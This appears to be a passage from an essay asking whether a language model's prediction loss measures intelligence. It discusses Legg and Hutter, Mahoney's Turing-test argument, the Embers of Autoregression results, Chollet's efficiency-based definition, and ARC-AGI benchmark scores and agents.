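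IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on Υ, because it earns rewards in only one fairly complicated environment. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter admit they don't know how well people would do on it, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people say 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so they conclude that preferring the simple pattern is part of what people mean by intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their focus on decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. Without the weighting, their intelligence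 formula would need another way to combine infinitely many environments.

Prediction is central to this definition. The agent with the highest possible Υ, called AIXI, uses Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction to work out what each action would lead to, but it then has to choose an action. Legg and Hutter write that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator", and they illustrate the difference between predicting and choosing well with a playground slide. An agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and get a much larger one on the way down. Over two turns, climbing yields more than five times as much reward as resting. An agent could predict this perfectly and still rest forever if it only ever picks the action with the best immediate reward.

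They made a similar complaint about compression tests. A young child knows a lot about how to act in the world, but almost none of that knowledge would help compress an encyclopedia.

### Would perfect prediction be enough?

Mahoney takes the opposite side. He argues that ideal text prediction would be enough to pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The argument is short:

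1. Let P be the probability distribution over everything people might write, including whole conversations.
2. A machine that can compute P can also compute how likely each answer is after a given question. It divides the probability of the question and answer together by the probability of the question alone.
3. The machine draws its answers from this distribution. They then vary exactly as a person's answers would, and the judge has nothing to go on.

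One objection is that people understand language but compress it badly. Mahoney replies that people easily do the hard part, which is judging what text is likely. Anyone can tell that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses are rod". But people can't assign codes, because the sender and the receiver would have to compute identical probabilities, and brains are too noisy for that. Players in the second game may likewise have known more than they could express as percentages.

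The argument is sound for a perfect predictor, but no such predictor exists. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* extends it to imperfect predictors and finds that, under reasonable assumptions, halving the avoidable part of the loss doubles how long a model can pass as human in the test. As a rough example, suppose each token gives an ideal judge 0.1 bits of evidence that the writer is a machine. After 100 tokens the judge has 10 bits, or odds of about a thousand to one. At 0.05 bits per token, the judge needs 200 tokens to reach the same odds.

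The same essay treats peer review as a Turing test for scientists and estimates that a scaled-up GPT able to pass it would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. That standard is far too strict, because an ideal judge can identify the model from any deviation from human writing, even slight overuse of a harmless word, whereas a mathematician only has to be right. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 has already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. GPT-5.6 is not just a scaled-up predictor, because it was also trained with reinforcement learning, but the case still illustrates that a model can do advanced mathematics without imitating human writing perfectly.

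A system can also predict people's answers perfectly and still give wrong ones. A perfect imitator of people would reproduce their arithmetic mistakes. Legg and Hutter made this complaint about the Turing test, which a machine can fail by calculating too fast or never mistyping. A perfect predictor may have to compute the right answer to estimate how often people get it wrong, but if it only imitates them, it will often give the wrong one.

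### Traces of the training task

If a model's abilities come from predicting text, its mistakes should reflect that origin. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compare such mistakes to lower back pain, which people get partly because they walk upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs. Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it. The researchers expected models to do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

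They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found what they expected. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Put a list of words in reverse order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare rules) | 42% | 23% |

The first two rows differ in whether the right answer is an ordinary sentence or an improbable string of words. In another test, GPT-4 decoded a sentence whose letters had all moved 13 places along the alphabet. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, the model answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," though the sentence was about something not being planned from the beginning. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12.

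The mistake makes sense for a predictor. Suppose GPT-4's work on the cipher favours the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times likelier to come next in ordinary English. Combining the two gives odds of 5 to 1 for the wrong word. Combining them this way would be the best policy for reading a smudged letter, but it is a bad one for decoding a cipher. If the model gets better at ciphers, so that its work favours the right word by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds become 100 to 1 for the right word. The bias should therefore shrink as skill increases, but not disappear entirely.

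The follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated the tests with o1, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason. Although o1 did much better than earlier models on many of them, it still did better on likely text than on unlikely text. GPT-4 and o1 are now old models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Improbable answers are rare in ordinary text, so a weakness on them barely raises a model's average loss. A low loss is therefore better evidence of skill at what people often write than of skill at many other things we might want from an intelligent system, such as finding a new proof.

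### Intelligence as learning efficiently

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objects to measuring skill at all. Developers who know the task in advance can buy as much skill as they like, by building in knowledge or by supplying more training data, and the resulting system may be useless at anything else. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence instead as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some technicalities, a system's score is the average over many tasks of

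skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already knew about the task, and experience is what it learned during training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. If two systems reach the same skill, the one that needed half as much information gets twice the score.

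By this standard, a low loss achieved by training on a vast amount of text is weak evidence of intelligence. Mahoney estimates that a person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly 5,600 gigabytes. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Chollet counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner, and much of the web is neither. Chollet thinks evolution doesn't close the gap, because genes carry little information about the world, and most of the built-in knowledge they do carry, such as a sense of objects and of small numbers, is common to many species.

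Chollet also denies that the shortest explanation of past data is the best preparation for new data. In his example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". A very short rule, "true if above zero", fits both but mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

This example is weaker than it looks. The two programs disagree only between −0.3 and 0, and if the correct answer at −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have done better. Chollet's formula itself provides a better argument, because it rewards coping with situations unlike the training data. Held-out loss measures performance on more text from the same source as the training data, so it need not reward this.

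Defenders of language models answer the complaint about data by pointing to in-context learning, arguing that a model acquires a skill quickly when it picks up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. They compare pretraining to human evolution and a person's childhood combined, so they think the fair test is how fast the trained model learns something new.

Chollet's formula is consistent with this reply because it counts prior knowledge against a model only if that knowledge is relevant to the task. A model that had read the whole web could still score well on a task if the web contained nothing useful about it. The open question is whether models can do well on such tasks.

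### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests, a series of puzzles that require only the basic knowledge he thinks everyone is born with. In the first two, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things.

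ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, lists these scores for 2026:

| Model | Month | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

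The third test also counts how many actions a player needs, which comes close to what Chollet means by experience. About 500 members of the public set the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. On this test, at least, the best models now learn from less experience than people do, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

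That is a strong answer to the charge that language models only know what they have read, but it doesn't address Chollet's complaint about pretraining itself, since the models still needed thousands of lifetimes of text before they could play. Some of that text may also have helped them with the games, because the web is full of writing about puzzles and video games. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most real problems.

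*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude at one class of puzzle. Results from the annual competition give this some support. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that all the winning programs run offline. Teams that know the format can evidently prepare for it, as Chollet warned in 2019.

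ARC-AGI-2 scores rise as loss falls across the four Claude models that appear in both Anthropic's loss record and ARC Prize's list. In order of falling loss, Fable 5 scored 89.2%, Fable 5.1 scored 90.0%, Opus 5.5 scored 93.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%. The test is meant to keep models from scoring well just by training on more data. Four models are very few, and better post-training may explain part of the pattern. But if lower loss reflected only a bigger store of facts, one would not expect it to go with better scores on puzzles that require hardly any facts.

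### From spectator to agent

The ARC-AGI-3 results also bear on Legg and Hutter's objection that a predictor only observes. Pretraining is entirely passive, because the model's predictions don't change the text it learns from. Yet developers have turned base models into agents. GPT-5.6 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, modelled the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

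These agents relied heavily on prediction, using it much as AIXI does. They predicted how the game would respond to each action and then chose among the actions. But they also had reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can raise ability a great deal at the same loss. Their record is good evidence that a strong predictor can become a strong agent, though it doesn't show that prediction alone would have produced one.

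An agent's success also depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of connecting software, but the base model, and therefore its loss, was the same in both. In the standard version, the model kept only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. In the other, it also kept its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed, and its best score was 99.9%.
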